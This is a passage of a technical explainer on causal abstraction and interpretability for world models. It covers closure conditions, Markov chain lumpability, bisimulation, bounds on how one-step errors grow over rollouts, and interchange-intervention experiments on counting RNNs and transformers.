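In the moving-object example, each step adds the constant velocity $v$ to the position $x$, so position and velocity together have closure. Position alone does not, because the states $(4,1)$ and $(4,2)$ both have $x=4$ but their next positions are 5 and 6. Velocity alone has closure because it never changes, but it isn't enough to determine whether the object will reach 10.

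Closure also depends on the available actions. While the object coasts, its predicted final position stays the same from step to step, so that prediction is a closed summary. It is no longer closed if the agent can stop the object at once. At the start of a five-step rollout, the states $(4,1)$ and $(9,0)$ both have a predicted final position of 9. If the agent stops the object immediately, the first prediction becomes 4 and the second remains 9.

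### From one step to every horizon

If closure holds exactly for one step, the high-level model stays correct for any number of steps. Start it at $z_0=\tau(s_0)$ and give it the same actions as the network, so that $z_{k+1}=G(z_k,a_k)$. The two agree at the start by construction. Suppose they still agree after $k$ steps, so that $z_k=\tau(s_k)$. Then

$$z_{k+1} = G(z_k,a_k) = G\big(\tau(s_k),a_k\big) = \tau\big(F(s_k,a_k)\big) = \tau(s_{k+1})$$

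and they agree after $k+1$ steps as well. By induction, they agree at every horizon. The proof also works with a separate map for each timestep, as long as $\tau_{k+1}(F(s,a)) = G_k(\tau_k(s),a)$.

The same argument covers one-shot edits. After an edit, the high-level model restarts from the values $\tau$ gives for the edited state, and the induction continues. All edits that produce the same high-level values therefore lead to the same high-level future, so "set the variable to this value" has a definite effect. Adding 5 to $x$ and adding 1 to $v$ have different effects after step 5 because the final position alone is not a closed summary of a rollout that continues.

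The condition also has to hold at the edited states. A network might satisfy it on the states of ordinary rollouts but violate it elsewhere, so tests of closure in trained networks follow an edit over several steps.

The shared actions are another assumption. If a policy chooses each action from the full state, either the summary has to determine that choice or the experimenter has to supply the actions. Suppose the policy brakes whenever a warning lamp is on. A summary of position and velocity is then no longer closed unless it also includes whether the lamp is on.

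A closed summary is not necessarily informative. A summary with only one possible value is always closed, and so is the complete state. In a lung cancer example from *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023), reducing a model to smoking and a health index produced an error of about 0.385, while reducing it to a single variable produced an error of zero, because a model with one variable has no causal relationships to get wrong. A useful explanation needs a small, closed summary that includes the outcome of interest.

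### Grouping the states of a Markov chain

World models such as Dreamer draw part of the next state at random, so the high-level model has to predict probabilities. The classical theory for this case concerns Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. A Markov chain is strongly lumpable if one can merge its states into groups that also form a Markov chain, with the same transition probabilities for every starting distribution.

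Take four states, and let group A contain states 1 and 2 and group B contain states 3 and 4. In these two chains, each row lists the probabilities of moving from one state to states 1 to 4:

$$P_{\text{equal}}=\begin{bmatrix}0.7&0&0.3&0\\0.2&0.5&0.1&0.2\\0.1&0.1&0.4&0.4\\0.1&0.1&0.4&0.4\end{bmatrix}\qquad P_{\text{unequal}}=\begin{bmatrix}0.9&0&0.05&0.05\\0&0.5&0.25&0.25\\0.1&0.1&0.4&0.4\\0.1&0.1&0.4&0.4\end{bmatrix}$$

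In the first chain, the probability of leaving A is 0.3 from state 1 and $0.1+0.2=0.3$ from state 2. Both states in B return to A with probability 0.2. The probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 are therefore enough to define the grouped chain, even though the rows for states 1 and 2 differ.

In the second chain, the probability of leaving A is 0.1 from state 1 and 0.5 from state 2. If the chain is equally likely to start in either, the average of 0.3 is correct for the first step. But a chain that is still in A after that step is more likely to be in state 1, so the probability of leaving falls to 0.24 at the second step and keeps falling towards 0.1. A grouped model that uses 0.3 throughout gets worse with the horizon:

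| Steps | Grouped model's probability of never having left A | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| 15 | 0.005 | 0.103 |

After 15 steps the grouped model is wrong by a factor of about 22, although it was exactly right for the first step.

An experimenter who "sets the group to A" faces the same problem. The chance of leaving A at the next step is 0.1 if the experimenter puts the chain in state 1 and 0.5 if they put it in state 2. If they use each state half the time and report only the average, the grouped model looks perfect at one step.

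Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026), in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, compare three ways to handle merged states whose exit probabilities differ: use a weighted average of the probabilities, use an interval that contains all of them, or treat the choice among the merged states as an opponent's move in a game. For the second chain, the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.5. The probability of staying in A for 15 steps then lies between 0.00003 and 0.21, a range that includes the true value but does little to narrow it down. Alternatively, the researcher can keep states 1 and 2 separate and merge only 3 and 4, which restores closure but adds a third high-level value.

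### Closure in data and closure under edits

In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) place lumpability in a more general theory of self-contained high-level processes. A high-level process is informationally closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the full low-level past does. It is causally closed if every low-level distinction that matters for its future is visible at the high level. They prove that the two conditions are equivalent.

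Their third condition, computational closure, takes the smallest machine that can predict each process and requires the high-level machine to be a coarser version of the low-level one. For groupings of present states, causal closure implies computational closure, but computational closure does not imply causal closure. The counterexample, which matters to anyone who explains a network from its ordinary behaviour, is again a four-state chain with groups A and B. From states 1 and 3, the chain moves to state 1 or 2, and from states 2 and 4 it moves to state 3 or 4, in each case with equal probability.

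If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of groups has the same distribution as a series of fair coin flips, so a coin flip is a perfect high-level model of the observed data. Yet states 1 and 3 always lead to A, and states 2 and 4 always lead to B. Replacing state 1 with state 2 therefore leaves the present group unchanged but changes the next one from A to B. This swap immediately reveals a dependence on the underlying state that passively observing the groups from the uniform start never would. Such a chain is only weakly lumpable, meaning that the groups form a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution but not for all of them.

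Strong lumpability rules this out. Rosas and colleagues prove that it guarantees informational closure for a stationary chain that satisfies two standard regularity conditions, though they note that lumpable groupings are the exception. Imagined rollouts are short and start from chosen states, so the stationarity assumption limits the theorem's use for them, and comparing the exit probabilities directly is often the better test. Rosas and colleagues also caution that causal closure guarantees the effects of interventions only if the system is fully observed. A network meets this requirement because an experimenter can record every number in it.

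Informational closure allows the high-level model to use its own history, while closure as defined above allows only the present values. The two differ for a chain that cycles through four states, $a \to b \to c \to d \to a$, with $a$ and $b$ in group A and $c$ and $d$ in group B. The present group alone is not enough to predict the next one, but Rosas and colleagues point out that the last two groups are. B then A is followed by A, and A then A is followed by B.

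A one-shot edit can make the prediction from history wrong. Suppose the chain has just moved from $d$ to $a$, so the last two groups are B and A, and the prediction is A. If the experimenter replaces $a$ with $b$, the group history stays the same, but the next state is $c$, in group B. To predict the edit's effect correctly, the high-level model needs a variable that records the position within each group, and the alignment map has to read that variable from the present state.

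Extra history may not even be enough for prediction. In another of their chains, the last two groups predict the next group as well as the entire history of groups does, but the exact low-level state gives at least 0.18 more bits of information about the next group.

### Adding actions: bisimulation and homomorphisms

Bisimulation is reinforcement learning's version of lumpability. A Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent's environment, specifies a reward and transition probabilities for every state and action. Two states are bisimilar if each action gives the same reward in both and the same probability of reaching each group of bisimilar states. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot whose task is washing dishes, for which kitchens that differ only in their wallpaper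 are bisimilar.

Zhang and colleagues train recurrent networks to predict the next observation, then use them to group histories by predicted future. They prove that the ideal version of this grouping, which the networks approximate, is the coarsest bisimilar one, and thus the smallest closed summary that preserves the rewards. To explain a world model, a researcher can replace the reward with the outcome of interest and look for the coarsest closed grouping that still separates, say, rollouts that reach 10 from rollouts that don't.

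A homomorphism of Markov decision processes can also match actions that have different names in different states. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) gives the example of walking, where "advance the free leg" is a right-leg command when the left foot is on the ground and a left-leg command when the right foot is. The closure condition becomes $\tau(F(s,a)) = G(\tau(s),\alpha(s,a))$, where $\alpha$ translates the low-level action $a$ into a high-level action, depending on the state $s$. For an object that can move in either direction, the high-level action "speed up" could mean a push to the left or to the right, depending on the sign of the object's velocity.

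Exact equality is a strict requirement for a trained network. Bisimulation metrics replace it with a distance, which adds the difference in immediate reward to a discounted distance between the distributions over next states. Rosas uses such a metric to bound how much value is lost by planning with a simplified problem. Assessing an explanation's accuracy requires a different bound, on the error in the high-level values themselves.

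### How a small one-step error grows

Suppose closure holds only approximately. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest one-step abstraction error along the rollout:

$$\big\|\tau(F(s_k,a_k)) - G(\tau(s_k),a_k)\big\| \le \varepsilon$$

Let $L$ be the largest factor by which the high-level update can stretch a difference between two high-level states, known as its Lipschitz constant:

$$\|G(z,a)-G(z',a)\| \le L\,\|z-z'\|$$

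After $k$ steps, the error of the high-level model is $e_k=\|\tau(s_k)-z_k\|$. To find the error one step later, compare both sides with $G(\tau(s_k),a_k)$, the prediction that the high-level model would have made from the correct values:

$$e_{k+1} \le \big\|\tau(s_{k+1})-G(\tau(s_k),a_k)\big\| + \big\|G(\tau(s_k),a_k)-G(z_k,a_k)\big\| \le \varepsilon + L\,e_k$$

The first term is the new error from this step, and the second is the old error after another application of $G$. If the high-level model starts with the correct values, repeating the inequality gives

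$$e_k \le \varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{k-1})$$

For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bounds are:

| Horizon | $L=0.9$ | $L=1$ | $L=1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.041 | 0.05 | 0.061 |
| 15 steps | 0.079 | 0.15 | 0.318 |
| 45 steps | 0.099 | 0.45 | 7.19 |

With $L=0.9$, the error cannot exceed 0.1, however long the rollout. With $L=1$, it can grow in proportion to the horizon, and with $L=1.1$ it can grow exponentially.

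The same sum appears throughout the literature on prediction errors in world models. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove it for random transitions, replacing $e_k$ with the distance between the predicted and true distributions. They can use the smaller of the learned model's and the environment's Lipschitz constants, because the intermediate comparison works with either one. Among recent papers, *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) uses the learned model's constant, and *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the environment's.

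For an abstraction without exact closure, only the constant of $G$ is available. Two network states with the same high-level values can have different successors, so the network doesn't define an update on high-level values whose stretching one could measure. The derivation in *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) comes closest to this situation. It compares a learned update with the encoded states of a real trajectory and measures the one-step error along that trajectory, without assuming that the compressed states have exact dynamics of their own.

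The value of $L$ depends on which states the rollout visits. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) requires the Lipschitz condition only on those states, which can give a much smaller constant than the worst case over all states. According to *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026), $L>1$ is normal in chaotic systems and when a robot handles objects. For example, if one object just clips an obstacle and another just misses it, a tiny difference in their positions becomes a large one in a single step.

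### Reading the bound

The bound can be far too pessimistic. Asadi and colleagues show that some deterministic linear models reach it, but this requires errors that add up without cancelling. If the errors at each step were independent and random, with no bias and a standard deviation of 0.01, the accumulated error at $L=1$ would have a standard deviation of only 0.039 after 15 steps.

A large $L$ can also exaggerate the growth. The moving object's update can stretch the ordinary distance between two states by a factor of 1.62 in one step. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the formula gives a bound of 22 after 15 steps. But the update stretches that much in only one direction, and the next step stretches the result by less. Multiplying out the 15 updates shows that the error can't exceed 1.09. An error of 0.01 in velocity at every step nearly reaches this limit, with a final error of 1.05 in position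 and 0.15 in velocity. When $G$ is simple enough, computing the updates' combined effect gives a tighter bound than multiplying their individual worst cases.

A small absolute error can still be large relative to the effect being measured. If $L<1$, the high-level update shrinks the effects of an edit along with the errors. Suppose $G$ multiplies every difference by exactly $L$, and the experimenter changes the initial value by 1. After 15 steps the predicted effect is 0.21 for $L=0.9$, 1 for $L=1$ and 4.18 for $L=1.1$. The error bounds are 39%, 15% and 8% of these effects, so the explanation with the smallest absolute error bound has the largest relative one. These percentages could double, because an effect is measured by comparing an edited rollout with an unedited one, and both may be wrong.

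For a yes-or-no outcome, the bound matters only near the threshold. If success means reaching 10, an error of at most 0.15 can make the predicted outcome wrong when the high-level model predicts a final position of 9.9, but not when it predicts 9.

Predicting the endpoint directly avoids this accumulation of error. *Beyond Myopic World Models* compares direct and step-by-step prediction for world models, and the comparison carries over to explanations. At $L=1.1$, a formula that predicts the value after 15 steps directly from the starting values has the better guarantee if its error is below 0.318. However, it doesn't give the state at the seventh step, and an experimenter who wants to edit the state there needs another formula for the remaining eight steps.

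### Variables that are either right or wrong

Distance isn't very useful for a variable such as "door open" or "door closed", so the natural measure is how often the two models agree. Suppose the high-level update gives the correct next value 98% of the time when it starts from the correct value. If failures are independent, the probability of 15 correct steps in a row is $0.98^{15}$, or about 74%, and the probability of 45 is about 40%.

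Failures often aren't independent, because the situations that cause them recur. An explanation might work perfectly in open space and fail near walls, and a rollout that is near a wall at one step will probably still be near it at the next. Suppose that 90% of rollouts never have a failure and the other 10% have one at a fifth of their steps. The average agreement per step is still 98%, but the share of rollouts without a failure is now 90%. If we assume nothing about independence, 98% agreement at each of 15 steps guarantees only that this share is between 70% and 98%. Counting the rollouts without a failure is therefore more informative than raising a one-step score to the 15th power.

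A rollout can also end with the correct value after being wrong along the way. For a variable that records whether a count is odd or even, a second mistake cancels the first. If mistakes are independent, the final value is correct in 77% of rollouts, while 74% have no mistake at all. Other variables, such as one that records whether a door has ever been open, stay wrong after a mistake. The 98% may also fall as the rollout goes on, if the network's states become less like those on which the researcher measured it.

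### A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction

None of these bounds on abstraction error involves the real world. Let $x_k$ be the real position at step $k$, $\tau(s_k)$ the position in the network's rollout and $z_k$ the position in the high-level model. Then

$$|z_k-x_k| \le \underbrace{|z_k-\tau(s_k)|}_{\text{abstraction error}} + \underbrace{|\tau(s_k)-x_k|}_{\text{model error}}$$

An explanation can fit a network perfectly even when the network ignores friction and predicts the wrong position. For example, suppose an object starts at position 4 with velocity 2, and friction halves its velocity after every step. After five steps the object is at 7.875, but the network predicts 14. The explanation "halve the velocity each time" describes the world correctly but has an abstraction error of 6.125, while "add the same velocity each time" has an error of zero.

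A researcher who checked these explanations against recorded data would choose the wrong one. To test an explanation, they have to compare it with the network's own rollouts, including rollouts after edits. They have to measure model error separately, by comparing unrolled predictions with what happened.

The two errors can also cancel. If the network predicts a position 0.5 too high, and the high-level model predicts one 0.5 lower than the network does, the high-level model gets the true position exactly right. Rischel and Weichwald (2021) note more generally, in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, that a simplified model may be closer to reality than the model it simplifies. A high-level model's accuracy about the world is therefore weak evidence that it describes the network.

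Rischel and Weichwald also propose a game that measures how well a model matches reality. One player picks an intervention, then tosses a coin to decide whether to carry it out in the real world or sample the result from the model. The other player sees the intervention and the result, and states the probability that the result is real. The second player's best possible average score equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of real and model results, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The game would measure model error by comparing real outcomes with the network's predictions, and abstraction error by comparing the network's translated outcomes with the high-level model's.

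### Which errors add up

Researchers often simplify in stages. They might first reduce a network to 20 variables and then reduce those to a position and a velocity. Rubenstein and colleagues had already shown that exact transformations can be chained without any loss. Rischel and Weichwald extend this to inexact ones and prove that the error of the whole is at most the sum of the errors of the stages:

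$$\text{error}(\text{both stages}) \le \text{error}(\text{first}) + \text{error}(\text{second})$$

This holds for their measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence), but not for the more familiar KL divergence. Their example is a model of a room with two air conditioners. Removing the influence of one produces a KL divergence of 0.22, and then removing the influence of the other produces 0.39. The KL divergence between the first and last models is 1.52, more than twice the sum. With both air conditioners at their highest setting, the original model gives a temperature above the lowest level in 39% of cases, and the final model does so in 0.01%. The Jensen–Shannon distances for the two steps are 0.20 and 0.22, and the distance between the first and last models is 0.37, less than the sum of 0.42.

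For one-step errors to add up with no factor $L$, the error measure must satisfy the triangle inequality, and passing two distributions through the same further step must not increase the distance between them. The Jensen–Shannon distance has both properties, so one-step errors of 0.01 add up to at most 0.15 over 15 steps. However, it ignores how close two values are. If one model predicts a position of exactly 9 and the other exactly 9.01, the distance is at its maximum of 1.

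Asadi and colleagues raise the same objection to the KL divergence and to total variation, another common measure. They prefer the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For the positions 9 and 9.01, it is 0.01. But an update that stretches differences also stretches this distance, which brings back the factor $L$. So the Jensen–Shannon distance suits variables with a few separate values, such as the groups in a Markov chain, while the Wasserstein distance suits positions and velocities.

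Zennaro and colleagues confirm that errors add up across stages of simplification, but they also show that errors along a causal chain may not. An abstraction can have zero error from $X$ to $Y$ and from $Y$ to $Z$ and still be wrong from $X$ to $Z$. This can happen if $X$ also affects $Z$ directly and the high-level model omits that connection.

For example, let $X$ be a fair coin, let $Y$ copy $X$, and let $Z$ be 1 if $X$ and $Y$ differ and 0 otherwise. In the high-level model, $Y$ also copies $X$, but $Z$ is a separate fair coin. Setting $X$ has the same effect on $Y$ in both models. Setting $Y$ leaves $X$ random, so $Z$ is a fair coin in both. But when only $X$ is set, $Z$ is always 0 in the original model and is 0 only half the time in the high-level model.

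In a rollout, $X$ could be a trace of the first state that the network keeps alongside the high-level variable $Y$ and uses again two steps later. Tests that set $Y$ while the trace varies at random would average out its influence. The error recursion avoids this problem because $\varepsilon$ must bound the error for each complete network state separately. When $X$ and $Y$ are both 0, the network always gives $Z=0$ while the high-level model gives $Z=0$ probability 1/2, so $\varepsilon$ is large. A low average error over interventions doesn't rule out the problem, even if the average is low at every step.

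A high-level model can pass separate tests of two variables and still fail when both are set together. Suppose two variables both copy the same fair coin, and the outcome is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. Setting either one alone makes the outcome random, so a high-level model in which the outcome is a coin flip passes both tests. But setting both determines the outcome, so the model fails. An experimenter therefore still has to swap position and velocity together, even if swapping each one separately has succeeded.

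## Interchange experiments on recurrent networks that count

Position and velocity fit the moving object because the example was built that way, but a trained network might store its variables differently at every step. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) tests this on networks that learn to count. The network reads some number of tokens and must then produce the same number of tokens. No token stands for a number, and the network learns only by predicting the next token.

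Each sequence has a start marker, 1 to 20 demonstration tokens, a trigger, an equal number of response tokens and an end marker. Training left out the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 to check that the networks generalise. There are three main versions of the task:

- **Multi-Object:** three kinds of demonstration token, which all count the same, and a separate response token.
- **Single-Object:** one kind of demonstration token and a separate response token.
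- **Same-Object:** the same token for demonstration and response.

In the first two versions, the token itself shows whether to count up or down. In the Same-Object version, the same token must raise the count before the trigger and lower it afterwards, so the network has to remember whether the trigger has appeared.

Grant and colleagues trained five LSTMs and five GRUs (a simpler recurrent design with a single state vector) on each version, and analysed networks that got more than 99% of sequences right. The task has no agent choosing actions and no physics to learn, so the networks are not producing imagined rollouts. Counting is a useful task because a researcher can write down the plausible programs in advance.

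### Three programs and one swap

The Up-Down program has a single count that rises with each demonstration token and falls with each response, plus a phase variable that records whether the trigger has appeared. It ends the sequence when the count returns to zero. The Up-Up program counts demonstrations and responses separately and stops when the two counts are equal. A third program stores no count. It recomputes the count from the whole input at every step, adding 1 for each demonstration token and subtracting 1 for each response.

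All three give the same output, so only an intervention can distinguish them. Suppose the base run has had 3 demonstrations and 1 response, and the source run has had 5 demonstrations and 3 responses. Both have 2 responses to go, so if the network uses Up-Down, swapping the count changes nothing. If it uses Up-Up, swapping the demonstration count leaves 5 demonstrations and 1 response, so the network should produce 4 more responses.

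To find each variable, Grant and colleagues used distributed alignment search, picking steps in the base and source sequences independently. The same rotation had to work for every pair of steps. In one example, the source has just read three demonstration tokens, while the base has read one demonstration token, the trigger and one response, and is about to end. After a successful swap of the count, the base run produces three more responses and then ends. This works only if the network stores "three" the same way when counting up and when counting down.

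A swap counts as correct only if every later token that the task determines is right, including the end marker. The IIA on new swaps was:

| Network and variable | Multi-Object | Single-Object | Same-Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, count (Up-Down) | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| GRU, phase (Up-Down) | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| GRU, demonstration count (Up-Up) | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| GRU, response count (Up-Up) | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
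| LSTM, count (Up-Down) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| LSTM, phase (Up-Down) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| LSTM, demonstration count (Up-Up) | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| LSTM, response count (Up-Up) | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

Up-Down clearly performs best in the first two versions of the task. An experiment can therefore test the claim that one map is shared across timesteps, and here the claim mostly holds.

The response count is always 0 before the trigger, so swapping it between two steps in that period should do nothing, and a swap with no effect passes. The middling scores for Up-Up therefore don't mean that the networks half-implement it. The phase has the same problem because about half of all random pairs of steps are in the same phase, so its score of 0.94 should be compared with roughly 0.5 rather than zero.

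### Neurons, large numbers and wide states

In a small LSTM with 20 neurons, two neurons visibly rose and fell with the count. Swapping both gave an IIA of only 0.399, and the errors followed no consistent pattern, such as off by one. When Grant and colleagues instead fitted a linear map that put the count in a single coordinate, the IIA in the same network was 0.826. That coordinate draws on many neurons, including some that don't visibly track the count.

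Plotting the coordinate over time also shows an exception to the shared map. The coordinate moves by about one unit per demonstration token, but it moves one unit too far at the trigger and then drops by two at the first response, returning it to the correct value. The interventions in the table never used the trigger or the start and end markers, so the map is shared across the counting steps but not necessarily across the whole sequence.

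Even at the counting steps, the variable is not as discrete as a program's integer. In the Multi-Object GRUs, IIA fell fairly smoothly as the counts got larger and as the difference between the base and source counts grew. People comparing numbers show similar effects. Grant and colleagues suggest that the pattern may arise partly because small numbers appear more often in training, since every sequence that reaches 20 also passes through them, and the data for fitting the rotation has the same imbalance. A larger count also leaves more tokens to predict, all of which must be correct, so the decline may partly reflect the longer horizon.

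GRUs with larger states had higher IIA, even though many of the smaller ones also solved the task. One possible reason is that a larger space makes it easier to store two variables at right angles, as a rotation requires. Another is that distributed alignment search can find high IIA even in random networks if they are wide enough. The training curves are evidence against this second explanation, because IIA started near zero and rose at about the same time as task accuracy.

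### When two programs fit the same network

The rotation fails on the Same-Object GRUs, with an IIA of 0.37 for both count and phase. Grant and colleagues then replaced it with a general linear map,

$$z = X(h+b)$$

where $h$ is the recurrent state, $X$ is any invertible matrix of the form they trained, and $b$ is a fixed shift. The IIA rose to 0.99 for both variables.

A linear map can do this because it allows variables to lie at any angle to one another. Suppose a state of two numbers stores the count $c$ along $(1,0)$ and the phase $p$ along $(0.6,0.8)$:

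$$h = c\,(1,0) + p\,(0.6,0.8)$$

The base run has $c=3$ and $p=0$, which puts it at $(3,0)$. The source has $c=5$ and $p=1$, which puts it at $(5.6,0.8)$. Swapping only the phase should move the base to $(3.6,0.8)$. Swapping only the second coordinate instead gives $(3,0.8)$, which has the right phase but a count of 2.4. A linear map avoids this mistake by computing the count as $h_1-0.75\,h_2$, which removes the phase's contribution to $h_1$.

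But the linear map also fitted the rival program. In the Same-Object GRUs, it gave 0.97 for the demonstration count and 0.98 for the response count, so both programs passed 95%. In the Multi-Object GRUs, where the rotation had fitted Up-Down better, the scores for the two Up-Up variables rose from below 0.5 to 0.92. In the LSTMs, every variable of both programs reached at least 0.97.

Grant and colleagues point out that the Up-Down count is the demonstration count minus the response count, which a linear map can compute. But Up-Up can fit only if the state contains more than Up-Down needs. A state that held only the Up-Down count and the phase would be the same after 5 demonstrations and 3 responses as after 3 demonstrations and 1 response, so no map could recover the demonstration count from it. The high scores therefore imply that the networks also keep some information about the demonstration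 count.

The Same-Object GRU probably uses that trace. Its state moves along a line during the demonstrations, jumps to the start of a parallel line at the trigger, and then moves in the same direction at a speed that depends on the total. In the Multi-Object GRU, the state moves back the way it came, as Up-Down would suggest. There the total may remain in the state even though the network does not use it, and the linear map may connect it to whatever controls the output, as happened with the carry digit in Llama.

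A high IIA under a linear map shows that an experimenter can read a variable, change it and predict the result, but not that the network runs that program rather than another. Grant and colleagues therefore don't conclude that the Same-Object GRU has separate count and phase variables in the way the Multi-Object GRU does. Restricting the linear map to one coordinate only sometimes helps distinguish the programs. In the Multi-Object GRUs it favours Up-Down, with 0.94 for the count against 0.76 for the demonstration count. In the Same-Object GRUs the best score is 0.89, for the response count of Up-Up, while the Up-Down count gets 0.68.

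Linear maps can't fit every program, however. Grant and colleagues wrote a third program, based on how the Same-Object GRU's state moves, that measures progress towards a fixed goal of 20. Each response adds 4 after 5 demonstrations and 2 after 10. With a rotation, this program had an IIA of 58.1% in a Same-Object GRU, low but above the 25% to 40% of the two simple programs. With a linear map, it reached 89.4%, below the simple programs' 97% to 99%, and only 72.2% in a Multi-Object GRU. Interchange interventions can only rank programs that someone has proposed, and none of these three fits the Same-Object GRU well under a rotation, so its actual algorithm may be one that nobody has written down.

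A high score also doesn't guarantee that the network would ever reach the swapped state on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that swaps often produce unnatural states. For example, if the natural states fill a circle, combining the horizontal coordinate of one with the vertical coordinate of another can give a point outside it. This is harmless if the network ignores the difference. But in a small hand-built network in the paper, a swap produced the expected answer only by activating a unit that is inactive in every natural case with that answer. Other changes have no effect in one context but do have an effect in another, which matters for recurrent networks because the edited state passes through many more steps.

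An added training term that pulls swapped states towards natural states with the intended values reduced the problem. In a synthetic test, the measured distance between swapped and natural states fell from 0.032 to 0.007. IIA hardly changed, from 0.997 to 0.999, so it would not have revealed the difference on its own.

### A count that no single state carries

A recurrent network has to carry everything it remembers in its state, whereas a transformer can use attention to go back to every earlier token at each step. Grant and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on the Multi-Object task and replaced the entire latest state after the first layer with one from another sequence. These transformers could only carry a count in that state, because later positions can't read the second layer's output.

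The transformer kept the base run's original behaviour after 96.4% of swaps. If the state carried the count, the transformer would have continued like the source run, so a high score here means that the swap failed to transfer the count. The score was 94.9% for transformers trained with random filler tokens, which prevent a network from inferring the count from a token's position. Distributed alignment search gave a similar result, with an IIA of only about 0.13 for a running count.

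The third program did much better. Swapping the contribution of a single token, +1 or −1, gave an IIA of 0.80, and 0.935 in the transformers trained with filler tokens. The lower figure suggests that the others partly relied on position. In a simplified transformer with one layer and no position information, attention can compute the sum directly:

$$\text{output} = \frac{\sum_i s_i v_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

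Here $v_i$ is the contribution of token $i$ and $s_i$ is its weight. If demonstration and response tokens contribute equal and opposite amounts, the numerator is zero exactly when there are equally many of each. Adding one more token's term to the sum should therefore change where the sequence ends, and it did so as predicted in every test.

Grant and colleagues also prove that a transformer needs at least $t$ layers to carry a state through $t$ steps if it can compute each state only from the one just before it. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers to follow objects through up to 100 rearrangements. These networks instead combined neighbouring moves into pairs, pairs into fours and so on, sometimes with a shortcut that first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. Combining 100 moves this way takes about 7 layers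 rather than 100.

Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step simulation. Their results suggest that the network computes the arrangement after 8 moves from the arrangement after 4 and the combined effect of the next 4, without using the arrangement after 7. In that case, an experimenter could find the arrangement after 7 in the network, edit it perfectly and still see no change in the arrangement after 8.

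### Swapping variables between networks

The same kind of swap can show whether two networks store a variable in an interchangeable form. In *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025), each network gets its own rotation, and the swap takes the variable from network $j$ and puts it into network $i$:

$$h_i' = Q_i^{-1}\big((I-P)\,Q_i h_i + P\,Q_j h_j\big)$$

Here $Q_i$ and $Q_j$ are the networks' rotations (with a scaling factor), and $P$ selects the shared coordinates. Training includes swaps in both directions and within each network, and the reported score is for the worst-performing direction.

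Interchange interventions transferred behaviour between Multi-Object GRUs trained from different random starts, but not between GRUs and transformers. Two standard similarity measures, which compare hidden states without intervening, did not reveal this difference, and GRUs and transformers scored as fairly similar on them. The failed transfer would be expected if the GRU carries a count and the transformer recomputes it.

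Grant also trained GRUs to produce the number of demonstration tokens modulo 4, or rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. A single numeric variable explained each network well, but swaps between networks trained on different tasks were less successful than swaps within one network. So two networks can use a number in the same role but encode it differently, and an alignment map fitted to one world model may not work for another trained for a different purpose.

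An older method, model stitching, replaces one network's entire state with a transformed state from the other. It worked almost perfectly even when the transformation passed on only two dimensions, while Model Alignment Search needed about four. Grant's explanation is that stitching is easier to satisfy, because it can use information that the source network ignores and needs only one workable state for each behaviour. Model Alignment Search has to leave the rest of the receiving network's state in place, though it can't guarantee that the swapped part contains nothing irrelevant.

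### World models built on transformers

Transformer world models generate a rollout by predicting a frame, adding it to their input and predicting the next. In Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, the frames are compressed representations, and each new one depends on the earlier ones and the actions. The state needed to restart such a model is therefore all the history still in its context, rather than a single vector.

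Suppose a model of this kind estimates velocity from the last two frames. The base run shows the object at 4, 5 and 6, and the source run at 4, 6 and 8. If the experimenter replaces only the latest base frame with the source's, the last two positions become 5 and 8, so the model estimates a velocity of 3 and predicts 11. In a recurrent model that stores position and velocity, copying the whole state would give 10. To set the velocity to 2 while leaving the object at 6, the experimenter has to change the previous frame to 4. Dreamer 4 also adds a little noise to past frames so that the model tolerates small errors in its own predictions, and this noise might also make it less sensitive to small edits.

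Generated frames can still carry information forward, much as written notes do for a language model. In one counting test, *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could read the final count from the model's state 99% of the time when the model had written out its progress, and 24% of the time when it hadn't. A position visible in each frame may persist in the same way, but velocity has to be worked out again.

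Some transformer world models have a hidden state that summarises the past. According to *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025), STORM and TWISTER pass such a state to the policy, whereas IRIS gives the policy only an image. Editing the hidden state could change the next action or prediction even if the model computes the following hidden state afresh from its history. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) found that shifting hidden states in IRIS changed its predictions correspondingly, so an editable variable can exist in a transformer without lasting through the rollout.

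Training can make a model more likely to carry a state from one step to the next. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a transformer together with a small network that predicts the transformer's next hidden state from the current one and the next token. They prove that if this prediction and ordinary next-token prediction are both perfect, the hidden state contains everything from the history needed to predict future tokens.

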